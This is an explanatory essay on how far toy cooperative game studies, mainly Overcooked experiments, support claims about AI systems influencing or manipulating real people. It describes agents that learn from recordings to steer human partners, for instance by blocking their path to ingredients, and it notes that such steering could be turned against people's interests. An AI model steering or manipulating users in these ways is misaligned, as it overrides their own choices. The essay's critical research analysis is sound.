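# What Toy Cooperative Games Can and Cannot Tell Us About AI Influence on Real People

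## The games, and the kinds of claim drawn from them

A toy cooperative game is a small, rule-bound task in which a person and an AI partner share a score. Researchers use these games to study how AI systems change what people do. They pair volunteers with an AI partner for a few minutes at a time and compare how people act with different partners. The usual game is a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks make soup in a kitchen with an awkward layout.

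In one of these studies, an AI partner got people to cook differently in a game. We may be able to infer a good deal from that result, or almost nothing, about an assistant that advises millions of people about their money, health or work. How much we can infer depends on the claim the result has to support, and on how far the game differs from the assistant in ways that matter to that claim.

### How the cooking game works

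Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) introduced the research version of Overcooked in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. They wanted a task in which working together was hard, and no existing environment was designed for that.

The kitchen is a gridworld, a game environment made of square tiles. Each tile is floor, a counter, a pot, a serving point, or a dispenser with an endless supply of onions or dishes. At each time step, both players act at once, each choosing one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, do nothing, or "interact". The effect of interacting depends on the tile in front of the player. For example, a player can pick up an onion at a dispenser and then drop it into a pot. Each player and each counter can hold one object at a time.

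To score, the pair must put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps while the soup cooks, move the soup to a dish and take it to the serving point. A delivery gives both players 20 points, whoever did the work. One soup takes nine uses of the interact action (six for the onions, then one each for the dish, the soup and the delivery), and the rest is walking and avoiding each other. A game often runs for 400 steps, which took three to six minutes in *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), a study of AI partners that steer their human teammates. Some versions add tomatoes or give extra points for certain soups.

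The game appeals to researchers because its rules are unambiguous and its score is a number. Both players can also see the whole kitchen, so any trouble in coordinating comes from the partner's behaviour and not from hidden information, as *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out. The game remains a standard test. For *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), researchers recruited 73 people online and had each of them play with six kinds of AI partner.

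The players also depend on each other, more in some layouts than in others. In Forced Coordination, neither player can reach everything needed to serve a soup. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across a counter is quicker than carrying them round, but either player could do the whole job alone. For *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025), Biswas, Palod and colleagues recruited 36 students and counted useful hand-offs, where one player's action makes the other's possible and the object ends up where the task needs it. In Forced Coordination, these hand-offs correlated strongly with the score (0.81, where 1 is a perfect correlation). In Counter Circuit the correlation was 0.19, and the AI partners failed to take up between 70 and 98 per cent of the hand-offs that people started. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), which presents a software kit for such experiments, reports a related problem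 in which the AI partner could do most of the cooking by itself, which hid whatever the people were learning.

A high score is weak evidence of influence, because a capable AI partner can produce one while ignoring the person. Supporting a claim about influence requires a record of what the person did differently.

### Influence, persuasion and manipulation

Influence here means any change that an AI system's behaviour causes in what a person does, believes or wants, whether the change is good or bad for them. The definition is deliberately broad, so it includes cases where an AI partner accidentally blocks a doorway and makes someone walk round.

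Influence can help the person being influenced. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a person and a robot cooking together. The person starts chopping tomatoes because they are close by. The robot is clumsy at plating, so the meal would be ready sooner if the person plated and the robot made the salad. The robot sets a plate down beside the person, who sees it and starts plating, which leaves both better off. The same paper calls influence a "double-edged sword", since a robot with a mistaken idea of what people want could just as easily steer them towards a worse result.

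Persuasion is narrower than influence. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google and Google DeepMind define it as influence directed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. Rational persuasion does this with facts and reasons that the person can weigh and reject. Manipulation gets round a person's reasoning instead of informing it, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts.

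Researchers do not agree on where manipulation begins. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, sort the competing definitions along four axes:

- incentives: whether changing the person raises the reward the system gets in training;
- intent: whether the system can be understood as planning for that change;
- covertness: how far the person is unaware of the attempt;
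- harm: whether the person ends up worse off.

Akbulut and colleagues consider manipulation inherently harmful because it subverts a person's judgement even when it fails. Carroll, Chan and colleagues allow that some cases may benefit people, such as making organ donation the default on a form.

The plate example fits some of these axes better than others. The rules give the partner an incentive to redirect the player, since a better division of labour earns more points. There is no harm as long as the two actually share a goal. Covertness is harder to judge, because the plate is in plain view but the player may not know that the partner put it there to redirect them. A log of moves cannot settle this, and asking the player afterwards is an imperfect check because the question itself may prompt a yes. A game result described as "manipulation" is therefore worth re-examining, since the data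 often show influence and an incentive for it but little about the player's reasoning.

### External validity as five questions

External validity is how far a study's result holds for other people, AI systems, outcomes, settings and lengths of time. This list adapts one from *External Validity*, a review for political scientists by Findley, Kikuta and Denly (2021). Each of the five items raises a question, and the answers look very different for a cooking game and for an assistant in daily use.

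| Question | Cooking-game study | Assistant in daily use |
|---|---|---|
| Which people? | A few dozen students or paid volunteers | Anyone who chooses to use it |
| Which AI system? | A program trained on the game, which moves but does not speak | A language model that talks, and that its developer replaces often |
| Which outcome? | Steps taken, objects picked up, points | Beliefs, purchases, votes, medical choices |
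| Which setting? | One kitchen, one known score for both players | The user's own affairs, with the system's training goals out of sight |
| How long? | Minutes | Months or years |

Findley and colleagues discuss time mostly in terms of dates, because an effect measured in 2000 may have disappeared by 2020. Dates also matter in AI studies, because the system studied may be out of use before the paper is published. Duration is a separate concern, since some kinds of influence may take many conversations to build up.

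Findley and colleagues also separate two kinds of inference that people often confuse. Generalising extends a result from a sample to the population it came from, such as from 73 online volunteers to everyone on the same platform, while transporting extends it to a different population. Moving from the game to an assistant is transporting, the harder kind, and it changes every row of the table at once. That makes the inference difficult, because the rows interact. In their example, a survey result about foreign aid and social trust might hold in a different year, or with a different measure of trust, but fail when both change together.

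Readers often can't rely on a paper to assess whether its findings apply beyond the study. Findley and colleagues coded more than 1,000 articles from 12 social science journals and found that about 65 per cent mentioned external validity, but very few gave it a dedicated discussion.

### Five claims of rising strength

The weakest claim is that an effect can occur. For example, a plate placed near a player can lead that player to plate the soup. Hong and colleagues print one run in which a player drops an onion and goes for the plate, but a single run doesn't show what the player would have done with no plate there. Even this claim requires randomly assigning games to have the plate near the player or not, then comparing how often players turn to plating. If the difference is larger than chance would explain, the claim holds.

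A claim about direction goes further, holding that a nearby plate makes plating more likely, not less, for other people in other places too. An assistant's counterpart to the plate might be a drafted reply that users can send with one click. Most users might send it, but some might resent the push and write their own. Gregory Mitchell's *Revisiting Truth or Triviality* (2012) compared 217 pairs of laboratory and field results from 82 earlier meta-analyses. The field result ran the opposite way in 30 pairs, or about one in seven, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Do Great Results in the Lab Hold Up in the Field*. Most of those reversals came from social psychology, which is probably the area closest to research on AI influence. Results from the psychology of work held up best. A claim about direction therefore needs repeated tests with different people, tasks and measures,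 including some chosen because the effect might reverse there.

The next kind of claim is about mechanism, or why the plate works. It may save the player a walk, or the player may read it as a message from the partner to do this part of the task. If the plate works because it is convenient, one that has been lying there since the start should work as well as one the partner has just put down. If it works as a message, the fresh plate should work better, even from a few tiles further away. An experimenter can run both versions in an afternoon. The answer affects whether the result is likely to apply outside the game. The effect of convenience would plausibly carry over to the one-click reply, but the effect of a message that people trust because they know the partner shares their score might not carry over to a system whose goals they cannot see.

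Size is the claim that most headlines rest on, and Findley and colleagues give a formula that shows why it travels badly. Leaving out two errors that random assignment usually removes, it reads:

*study estimate = effect in the target population + sample bias + variable bias*

Sample bias is the difference between the effect on people inside the study and on people outside it, multiplied by the share of the population left outside. Suppose, for illustration, that the plate raises the share of volunteers who plate the soup from 50 to 80 per cent, a gain of 30 points, but would add only 5 points among everybody else. The volunteers are a tiny share of the population, so the bias is close to 25 points. Recruiting ten times as many volunteers of the same kind would shrink the margin of error around the 30-point estimate but leave the bias unchanged. Variable bias comes from measuring one thing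 as a stand-in for another, here a lifted plate for a sent message, and collecting more data on plates can't show how large that bias is. Evidence about the size of an effect has to come from the people, system and outcome in question, or from something close to them.

The strongest claim is about how often this happens in ordinary use, and to how many people. That depends on three quantities. Propensity is how often the system attempts this kind of influence, exposure is the share of people who meet an attempt and how often they meet one, and efficacy is how much an attempt changes what they believe or do. Suppose an assistant has 10 million users, and in a given month 2 million of them ask one question where a ready-made reply could steer them. If the system steers on 5 per cent of those occasions, 100,000 people meet an attempt. If an attempt changes the choice of 20 in every 100, then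 20,000 people act differently. If the system instead steers on 0.05 per cent of occasions, the total falls to 200, with efficacy unchanged. A game can at best provide evidence about efficacy, because the experimenters decided what to train the partner to do. Propensity and exposure have to be estimated from tests of the assistant itself and records of its use. Each quantity also needs its own measurement, because Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how well it changed minds.

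These claims can be established out of order. A large trial on real users could measure the size of an effect before anyone knew its mechanism. But without knowing the mechanism, researchers would have little basis for guessing whether the effect would be the same size for the next model or group of users.

### What simple experiments are good for, and what they leave out

The best-known defence of artificial experiments is *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983), by the psychologist Douglas Mook. It argues that many experiments are meant to test a theory's predictions about what happens in the laboratory, not to predict what happens outside it. They can also show what is possible, even if it is rare. Artificial conditions can even strengthen a finding. For example, if people change their plans because a silent partner has put down a plate, then influence does not require language.

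Simple games can also disprove general claims. One showed that a program that plays well with copies of itself does not necessarily play well with people. Programs trained by playing against copies of themselves had already beaten human experts at Go, and Carroll, Shah and colleagues tested whether the same training would produce good teammates in the kitchen game. The programs did very well with their own copies and far worse with a model of human play. The pattern was the same with real players, but weaker.

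A cartoon kitchen is not in itself a reason to doubt that results generalise. Leonard Berkowitz and Edward Donnerstein argued in *External validity is more than skin deep* (1982) that generalising depends more on the meaning participants give to their actions than on how lifelike the setting looks. By that standard, it matters whether players took the plate as a suggestion from a partner or as a piece in a puzzle.

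*Unjustified Generalization* (Inbar, 2020) makes the case against such generalisation. Economists have had a similar dispute about laboratory games played for money. Inbar uses the example of stereotype threat, the idea that people do worse on a test when they fear confirming a bad stereotype about their group. Even a large laboratory effect that appeared every time would not show how much of the real gap in test scores it explains, because the experimenters chose the test items and the situation. Hundreds of such experiments still left researchers confident about real examinations, although the effect appeared to be smaller the more closely studies resembled high-stakes testing. Designers of influence games have the same freedom. Hong and colleagues deliberately chose tasks in which the AI partner had to change the person's behaviour to succeed. Such tasks are a sensible way to test whether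 an AI can influence someone, but they are poor evidence of how often it would.

Inbar accepts that experiments are essential for studying psychological processes and that existence proofs can be useful, so the dispute with Mook is mainly about the stronger claims. The kitchen game leaves out things that matter for those claims. The partner in the standard game cannot argue with, flatter or frighten players, and it doesn't have months to earn their trust, so the game may understate how much an assistant could influence people. But players also have little reason to resist a partner who shares their score, and they lose only a few steps by changing course, so the game may overstate that influence, and its scores don't show which error is larger.

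## Reading what a game experiment established

Papers on the cooking game usually report the team's score, which can rise even if the AI doesn't influence the person. A reader who wants to know whether an AI partner changed anyone's behaviour has to infer this from the score, the experiment's design and whatever else the researchers recorded.

### From simulated partners to real ones

In 2019 Carroll and colleagues studied whether an agent (a program that chooses its own moves) plays better with people if it has trained with a model of human play. For each of five kitchens, they recorded about 16 games between two people, split the recordings in half, and trained one program on each half to copy the players. The agent trained with one of these programs, and the other stood in for the human at test time, so that the agent was tested with a partner it had never practised with.

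With that stand-in, the agent trained on human play scored far more than agents trained by self-play, that is, with copies of themselves. The researchers then recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay, and paired each with one of three AI partners for all five kitchens. The agent trained on human play scored highest in three kitchens and about the same as the best alternative in the other two. It still had an advantage with real people, but a smaller one than in simulation.

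The researchers guess that people adapt and the simulated human cannot. In a small kitchen called Cramped Room, self-trained agents kept to one route to the serving point even when a person stood in the way, and people learned to keep clear. In Coordination Ring, where players can go round in either direction, these agents kept colliding with people until the people gave way. By the broad definition of influence, the poorer teammates were therefore changing people's behaviour too, though this showed up in the score only as a smaller loss.

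It is hard to say how much of the effect disappeared, because the two sets of scores come from slightly different agents. After the trials with people, the researchers improved their agents and updated the simulated results, but they did not repeat the trials. They also excluded 41 games, some because the recording was broken and many because the person was not trying to cook and mostly watched the agent or got in its way. Putting the uncooperative games back raises the p-value for the advantage over self-play (the probability of a gap at least that large if the two partners were equally good) from 0.01 to 0.06, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Leaving such games out is reasonable in a study of coordination, but a study of influence should include people who refuse to cooperate.

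An effect can fade even between two simulated partners. Carroll and colleagues tested a planner, a program that searches ahead for the best sequence of moves given a model of its partner. The planner did well with an exact model. With the model built from the other half of the recordings, it often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing, although both models came from the same pool of players. This happened partly because the researchers had removed all randomness from the simulated players' moves to make the search manageable, so nothing broke the loop.

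### Learning to steer from recordings

The 2019 agents learned to adapt to how people already played. In 2023, Hong and colleagues asked whether an agent could learn to change what people do so that the team scores more. They required the agent to learn from recordings alone, without practising with people or in a simulator.

For their first study, the researchers collected 20 games between two people under the normal rules, each 1,200 steps long. They added five more in which one player earned a small bonus for moving ingredients onto counters, without the other player knowing. The bonus was meant to produce untidy play, because people learn the normal game so quickly that their recordings show little variety. The researchers then relabelled each recorded step with the points it would earn in the task they wanted the agent to learn.

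The training method, offline reinforcement learning, gives every action in every situation a value: the points that the agent can expect from there on, with later points counting slightly less. In simplified form:

*value of an action = points it earns now + 0.99 × value of the best action in the next situation*

Suppose a soup earns 40 points instead of 20 if the human serves it. In one recorded game, a player finds a plate on the counter beside a finished soup and serves the soup ten steps later. Being in that position is worth 40 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 36 points. In another game, a player picks up a plate by mistake, puts it down near the partner, and earns no points. But putting the plate down led to a position worth 36, so the formula gives the act a value of 0.99 × 36, still about 36. The agent now has a reason to put plates near its partner deliberately.

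Researchers call this recombining of recorded pieces "stitching". An agent that merely imitated people would put plates near them as rarely as people do, and one that imitated only the highest-scoring games might never see it done. But an agent that learns by stitching may overestimate the value of a move that nobody made, and the recordings cannot correct the error. Hong and colleagues therefore used a variant called conservative Q-learning, which lowers its estimates of the value of moves missing from the data.

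The formula treats a partner's reactions as part of how the kitchen works, like the cooking time of a soup, so the method doesn't require a theory of why people pick up plates.

This is too crude for some tactics. A person going for the onions and one going for the tomatoes may be standing on the same tile, but blocking the onions only makes sense with the first. For a second study, Hong and colleagues added an estimate of the partner's hidden strategy. One network compresses the last four states of the game into eight numbers. A second network is trained to predict the partner's next move from those numbers, so they must contain information about the partner's strategy. Training also penalises sudden jumps in the estimate, on the assumption that people do not change plans at every step. The value of each action then depends on the eight numbers as well as the state of the kitchen.

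The agent learned from recordings of 20 games of 1,200 steps per kitchen. Soups made only of tomatoes were worth double in these games. One player knew this and so had a reason to steer the other, who knew only that some information was missing. From the recordings, the agent learned to stand between its partner and the onions, and to return to its own work once the partner turned towards the tomatoes. Another agent received the same recent history but had no prediction task, and it scored noticeably less, so the gain did not come simply from having more information.

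### Did the people change?

Ten people tested the agents in both studies. For each kitchen and training method, the researchers collected 30 games of 400 steps. Science News Explores' *AI learned how to influence humans by watching a video game* gives the scores for the first study's two altered tasks. When soups served by the human were worth double, teams with the offline-trained agent averaged 220 points, about 50 per cent more than with the next best method. When tomato soups were worth double, these teams averaged 165 points, about twice as many as other teams.

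Hong and colleagues recognized that such a gain might come entirely from the agent's own cooking. The printed game in which a player drops an onion to take the plate is not enough to rule this out. They also checked that the plate-passing tactic does not appear in the training recordings. This establishes that the agent put the tactic together itself, but not how often people responded to it.

A sharper test would use a scripted partner, a program that keeps to its plan even when the other player blocks it or passes it plates. Researchers would pair the same agents both with people and with the script, and compare the steering agent's lead in the two settings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it beats an imitating agent by 70 points when both play with people. A lead of 60 with the script would mean that most of the advantage came from better cooking, while a lead of 10 would mean that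 most of it depended on a partner who could respond.

Even a large fall can be misleading. The script may cook so badly that no agent can score much with it, which shrinks every lead towards zero. An agent trained to steer will also waste moves on a partner that never reacts, which makes influence look more important than it was. Reporting the best score that any agent can reach with the script would address the first problem, and counting the steps the agent spends on blocking would address the second.

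### Practice, and a kitchen that starts empty

In their second study, Hong and colleagues sought lasting influence on how a person plays. One natural test is to compare the reward in the first 100 steps of a game with the reward in the last 100. Lasting influence would raise the reward, but so would several other things.

The simplest explanation for a rise in reward is that every game starts with empty pots. A pair who play the same way throughout might take 70 steps to deliver their first soup, because nothing is under way, and then deliver one every 35 steps. Deliveries would fall at steps 70, 105, 140 and so on up to 385. The first 100 steps would contain one delivery, worth 20 points, and the last 100 would contain three, worth 60, so the reward would triple without either player changing how they play. Starting the comparison at step 101 would remove most of this problem.

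The effect of practice is harder to remove. People get used to the keys and the layout, and their contribution can keep changing over repeated games. A useful control is to measure the rise in reward with a partner that does not steer. If, in the same kitchen, reward climbs from 20 to 40 points with an imitating agent and from 20 to 60 with the steering agent, the empty pots and ordinary practice can account for about 20 of the 40 points gained with the steering agent. The remaining 20 are better evidence of influence, but not conclusive, because some partners are easier to get used to than others.

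If the score was on the screen in these tasks, a player could also have noticed that some soups were worth 40 points and others 20, and worked out the rule alone. An agent that caused the first 40-point delivery would deserve some credit for this, but the player's later choices would come from having learned a fact about the game.

The best evidence would be a count of what people did. In the task that rewards human deliveries, this means the share of finished soups that the person plated and served, early and late in the game, with each kind of partner. In the tomato task, it means how often a person who could reach both ingredients went for the tomatoes while the agent was not in the way. A preference would count as a change in the person's strategy only if it lasted after the agent stopped blocking the path.

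### What the players did not know

According to Science News Explores, nobody told the human players about the double points. The agent, however, was rewarded in training for following that rule. Hong and colleagues withheld the rule deliberately, because people usually play Overcooked close to the best strategy and leave an AI partner little to improve. Withholding a rule is a quick way to make room for improvement.

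A player who ignores the tomatoes under these conditions is badly informed, so the agent has no error of reasoning to correct. A line of text saying that tomato soups are worth double might have raised scores as much as the blocking did, or more. The study compared only silent programs, so it cannot show whether steering people works better than telling them. The large gains in the altered tasks show how much a partner with private information can help someone who lacks it. They give little evidence of how far an AI partner could influence a player who already knows the rules and has settled on a plan.

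The missing information probably also made players easier to steer. A player with no reason to prefer onions gives up nothing by avoiding them. Repeating the experiment with players who believe, rightly or wrongly, that onions are worth more would help test this.

### A shared score and a person's own wishes

Steering that raises the shared score in these experiments may not be in the person's interest, because the person may care about something other than points. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a player who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup, even where onion soup is the better strategy. An agent trained with a varied pool of simulated partners, all of them playing for points, ignored this preference and added onions to the player's tomatoes. This ruined the soup, since mixed orders earned nothing.

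The onion-blocking agent could do the reverse to a player who likes onions. The team's higher score would count as a success even though the agent had kept the player from the ingredient they wanted for the whole game, because the score measures a person's interests only if that person wants points.

A plate on the counter gives the player an extra option, which they can ignore, whereas blocking takes an option away and so works even on people who notice it and object. Micah Carroll, who led the 2019 study and had no part in this one, told Science News Explores that blocking may be fine in a game where the AI is trying to help its team score. He was worried about an AI that blocks people's access to places or information because it judges this to be good for them. He said someone might be happy for an AI to argue for a strategy without agreeing to be forced into it.

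The experiment provides some evidence about how an agent could learn to influence people against their interests, but not about how often it would succeed. An agent can learn to steer from recordings without sharing a goal with its partner, because the training procedure takes its goal from the labels on the recordings and nothing in it refers to the partner's welfare. If researchers relabelled the same games so that points went to the agent alone, the procedure would search for moves that earn those points in the same way. The success rate with people, however, does depend on a shared goal. The players in the recordings, and the people who tested the agents, had every reason to accept a plate from a teammate, whereas a player who lost points by accepting might do it once or twice and then stop.

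### Thirty games from ten people

Thirty games for each kitchen and method sounds like a fair number. But ten people played them, which comes to about three games each if they divided them equally, and three games by one person resemble each other. A quick player has three high scores and a confused one has three low scores. The standard correction is:

*effective number of games = number of games ÷ (1 + (games per person − 1) × correlation)*

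The correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between people. If it were 0.5, for example, the 30 games would give as much information about the average score as 30 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 15 games, each played by a different person. At a correlation of 0.2 they would be equivalent to about 21 such games, and at 0.8 to between 11 and 12.

Halving the effective number of games widens the margin of error by a factor of about 1.4. If single games vary with a standard deviation of 60 points, the standard error of the average is 11 points when 30 games count in full and 15.5 when they count as 15. A lead of 70 points would still be well outside the margin of error, but a lead of 25 might not be.

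Collecting more games from the same people hardly helps. If each of the ten played a hundred games, there would be 1,000 games, but with a correlation of 0.5 between games by the same person, the effective sample size would be just under 20. It would stay below 20 however many games they played. Thirty people playing once each would provide more information.

The correction is too strict when each person plays with both agents. A researcher can then subtract one score from the other, which removes the person's general skill and leaves one difference per person, ten in all. Ten differences can be convincing if they agree. If the agents were equally good, all ten people would score higher with the same agent by chance about twice in a thousand tries, and nine or more would do so about twice in a hundred. Eight or more would do so about 11 per cent of the time, so that result is weak evidence.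 Readers should therefore look for results for each person, or at least for error bars calculated across people, as Hong and colleagues give for their average scores.

Carroll and colleagues gave each person only one kind of partner, so differences between people don't cancel out and the full correction applies. Their main statistical test has 224 degrees of freedom, far more than 60 people could supply, so it must have treated each game as a separate observation. With five games per person and a correlation of 0.5 between one person's games, the correction divides the test statistic by about three, from 6.5 to 2.2, below the roughly 3.2 needed for significance at the 5 per cent level. With a correlation of 0.2, the result would still be significant. This is a rough calculation, and the simulated results and the pattern across kitchens support the same conclusion as the human scores. But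 the evidence that the simulated results carry over to people is weaker than the p-values suggest.

### Steering with two human teammates

*Beyond Partner Diversity*, the 2026 study of steering partners, builds influence into the training reward. Its agents first learn in teams made up entirely of programs, and an agent earns a small bonus when its move makes a teammate more likely to follow up:

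*influence bonus = chance of a follow-up after this move − chance of a follow-up judging from the situation alone*

A teammate follows up when, within four steps, it takes the action that should change the kitchen most. If it would have done that 20 per cent of the time anyway, and does it 50 per cent of the time once the agent has put an onion within reach, the bonus is 0.3 before scaling. Negative values count as zero.

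When the researchers rewarded agents directly for hand-offs, which are easier to count than influence, the average score in a three-player kitchen called Pipeline fell to 48, compared with 105 for agents with no bonus and 156 for agents with the influence bonus. In some runs the agents passed objects back and forth to collect the hand-off bonus. A high count of hand-offs is therefore poor evidence of useful influence unless someone also checks where the objects ended up.

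The finished agent also learns to steer the whole team. A predictor uses the last 20 steps to estimate which of five previously trained teams the current play most resembles. During training, the agent earns a reward whenever play moves towards the pattern of a higher-scoring team over the next ten steps.

Thirty people then tested the agent. Ten played one-on-one with an AI partner, and the other twenty formed ten pairs, each with an AI partner as a third teammate. Each pair shared one score, so those twenty people supply only ten data points. Everyone played three kitchens with each of three AI partners: the steering agent and two comparison agents, MEP and GAMMA, which had trained with deliberately varied simulated partners. The order of the partners was random, and players were not allowed to talk.

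Four of the twelve comparisons between the steering agent and a rival were statistically significant. In two-player Pipeline, people averaged 251 points with the steering agent, 217 with MEP and 174 with GAMMA. In three-player Forced Coordination, the averages were 479, 435 and 423. The third kitchen, Asymmetric Advantages, had no significant differences at either team size.

The comparison with GAMMA in Pipeline is the strongest of the four, with a corrected p-value of 0.0039. If the test was two-sided, as is usual, that is the lowest value possible with ten people and two comparisons, and it occurs only when all ten score higher with the same partner. The other three p-values are between 0.035 and 0.039. The researchers corrected for the two comparisons within each kitchen and team size, which is defensible for comparisons planned in advance. If they had corrected across all twelve, only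 the GAMMA result in Pipeline would have remained significant.

The researchers also tested the agent with two kinds of simulated partner, so their results show how well each kind predicted the trials with people. One kind was programs trained on the game. The other was GPT-5-mini, a language model from OpenAI, instructed to play as an agreeable, extraverted or neurotic teammate. The table gives the steering agent's gain over MEP.

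| Partners in the test | Two-player Pipeline | Three-player Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Programs trained on the game | 16.5% | 17% |
| GPT-5-mini with a personality | 107% | 76% |
| People | 16% | No significant gain |

With two players, the trained programs predicted the human result almost exactly, while the language model's prediction was more than six times too high. That error is a reason for caution when a paper offers language models as substitutes for volunteers, though the researchers intended these only to add variety. A percentage gain is also larger when the method it is compared with does badly. With three players, the human trial could not confirm a gain from either kind of simulation. Ten teams may have been too few to detect a 17 per cent improvement, so the human result is compatible with either a real gain or none.

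The word "influence" in this study describes how the agent trained. The main outcome with people was the team's score, and the paper's human results include no measure of whether anyone played differently because of the agent. A steering agent could have scored more by predicting its teammates well and filling the gaps they left. The questionnaires don't settle this either, since they covered trust, fluency, satisfaction and the balance of work. But the researchers are releasing recordings of all 90 games with two human players, so the question could be tested by comparing what teammates did after the agent put an object within their reach with what people did in similar positions beside MEP and GAMMA.

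## Who took part and what they had at stake

Counting moves can show that an AI partner changed what thirty people did. Whether the AI would change other people's behavior in the same way depends partly on how the researchers found those thirty and what the players stood to lose by going along with the AI.

### How a study notice selects its players

Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, had 25 people play the cooking game with four AI partners. They recruited on Prolific, a website for paid study participants, and filtered only for proficiency in English. But the notice advertised a study about playing with AI agents in the Overcooked video game, which would appeal more to people who like games. Players also needed a keyboard and a computer with at least 8 GB of memory, because the AI partners ran in the player's own browser to spare people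 in distant countries a slow connection. These requirements excluded anyone who had only a phone or an old laptop.

The researchers warned in the notice that they might reject people who consistently failed to score, but promised to accept anyone who was visibly trying. Someone slow with a keyboard might read that and choose another study. Such a warning keeps some players from ever starting and leaves no record of them, whereas Carroll and colleagues removed uncooperative games after they were played, so readers can see how many there were and put them back.

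Pay also affects who takes part. Sarkar and colleagues paid $10.33 for about 40 minutes. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, 73 players aged 19 to 72 (median 28.5) received $11 for a session that took a median of 34 minutes, or a little over $19 an hour. That is a decent wage for a game, but it will mostly attract people who have half an hour free and find $11 worth their time.

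Researchers can rarely compare the people who volunteer with those who don't. *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics* (Al-Ubaydli and List, 2013) describes an exception, in which Robert Slonim and colleagues studied 892 students on an introductory economics course. Nearly all of them completed some short tasks and a questionnaire in class, and then received a flyer for a laboratory experiment a week or so later. The students who took part tended to spend less money each week, work fewer hours, take more interest in economics and do voluntary work more often than those who didn't. Slonim and colleagues estimated that such students were overrepresented by more than two to one. The difference in voluntary work is a problem for research on influence, because people who like to help may also be quicker to go along with a teammate's plan.

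Recruitment can affect a study's main result even when everyone plays the same game. Sarkar and colleagues report that their best agent surpassed human-level performance in the Coordination Ring kitchen. Players averaged 3.68 with the agent and 3.25 with an expert human partner, but the second figure comes from a separate group of eight people, who played in person after trying all the AI partners. The extra practice should have helped them, but they may have been weaker players to begin with, or nervous with an expert in the room. The p-value for the difference was 0.045, so with a slightly different group of eight, the difference could have fallen short of statistical significance.

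### Bots and distracted people

Online researchers also have to ask whether a participant is a person at all. An AI agent can complete many web studies by itself, and a person can paste the questions into a chatbot. Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, set out to catch both. Participants in their two Prolific studies played a manager who assigns projects to either a human or an AI worker. Tracking software recorded mouse movements and noted when the study window lost focus. The researchers excluded anyone who did one of these things:

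- ticked a checkbox that was hidden from view, which a program reading the page's code might find;
- failed the comprehension quiz three or more times;
- spent a minute or more outside the study window, or left it five or more times;
- made two or fewer mouse movements per click, on average.

They fixed these rules in advance, based on pilot data, and kept recruiting until enough people had passed.

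| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Recruited | 344 | 905 |
| Failed the quality checks | 107 | 275 |
| Tried to take part more than once | 17 | 22 |
| Surplus to the target | 20 | 8 |
| Kept | 200 | 600 |

The 800 participants reported in the abstract came from 1,249 recruits, about three in ten of whom failed the checks. That failure rate doesn't measure how common AI agents are on Prolific, because it includes people who misread the instructions three times or left to answer the door. It also misses some cheating, since a participant who reads the questions aloud to a chatbot on a phone can pass every check.

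Excluding recruits who fail strict checks suits a study of considered judgement better than a study of influence, because a person who half-reads a suggestion and accepts it may be quite a typical user of an assistant. Suppose 31 of every 100 recruits fail, all of them real people, and an AI's advice shifts the other 69 by 10 points. If the effect on those who failed could be anything from 0 to 20 points, the average effect across all 100 is between 6.9 and 13.1 points. Reporting the result with and without the excluded people, where their data are usable, would narrow that range.

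AI agents that pass as human participants can distort a result badly. In one kitchen in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, replacing people with a language model raised the steering agent's gain from 16 to 107 per cent. If one player in ten had secretly been such a model, the study would have reported a gain of about 25 per cent instead of 16, assuming both kinds of player started from the same score.

The cooking game is probably harder to hand to a chatbot than a page of questions, because players must press keys in real time. The questionnaires about trust and enjoyment that follow the game don't have this protection. A check on mouse movements would not help with the game, because people play it on the keyboard.

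### Reweighting a sample of gamers

If a sample has the wrong mix of people, researchers can sometimes correct for it by calculating the effect in each group and then averaging with the right shares. Suppose an AI partner's suggestions shift the choices of people who play a lot of video games by 10 points, and those of everyone else by 2 points. In a sample that is 70 per cent gamers, the average effect is:

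*0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 points*

If only 20 per cent of an assistant's users are gamers, the average among them is:

*0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 points*

The game would have overstated the effect by a factor of two, even though every measurement in it was correct.

The numbers are invented, but there is some reason to expect gamers and non-gamers to differ. The best agent in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity* formed an internal estimate of its partner's skill. The researchers learned to read this estimate from games with program partners, then used the same method on games with people. The people grouped with the best-trained programs also reported the most experience with Overcooked, though the match was loose. With program partners, the agent's behaviour changed with the estimate. It dropped an onion in the nearest pot if its partner was skilled, and otherwise walked to a fuller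 pot to make sure at least one soup got started. So the same agent may behave somewhat differently with an experienced player than with a beginner, in addition to any difference in how they react to it.

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. For 30 non-gamers to stand for 80 per cent of users in a sample of 100, each must count more than nine times as much as a gamer. If scores vary equally in both groups, the usual formula shows that 100 people weighted this way give about as much precision as 46 unweighted people, and a sample of 73 gives about as much as 33. Most of the result then depends on the 22 or so non-gamers among the 73.

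The correction also works only for characteristics that someone recorded. Gaming experience, age and country are easy to ask about, and country can matter, as it did among the 10,101 participants in Akbulut and colleagues' manipulation study. Willingness to volunteer is harder to correct for, because everyone in the sample has it. Al-Ubaydli and List explain that random assignment makes treated and untreated volunteers comparable, so the effect is right for volunteers, but people may volunteer because they expect the treatment to suit them. Someone who finds AI suggestions useful is more likely to join a study of AI partners and also more likely to follow a suggestion in it. A 28-year-old gamer who would never join such a study may react quite differently from one who did, and weighting by age or gaming experience cannot correct for that difference.

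### People who are missing altogether

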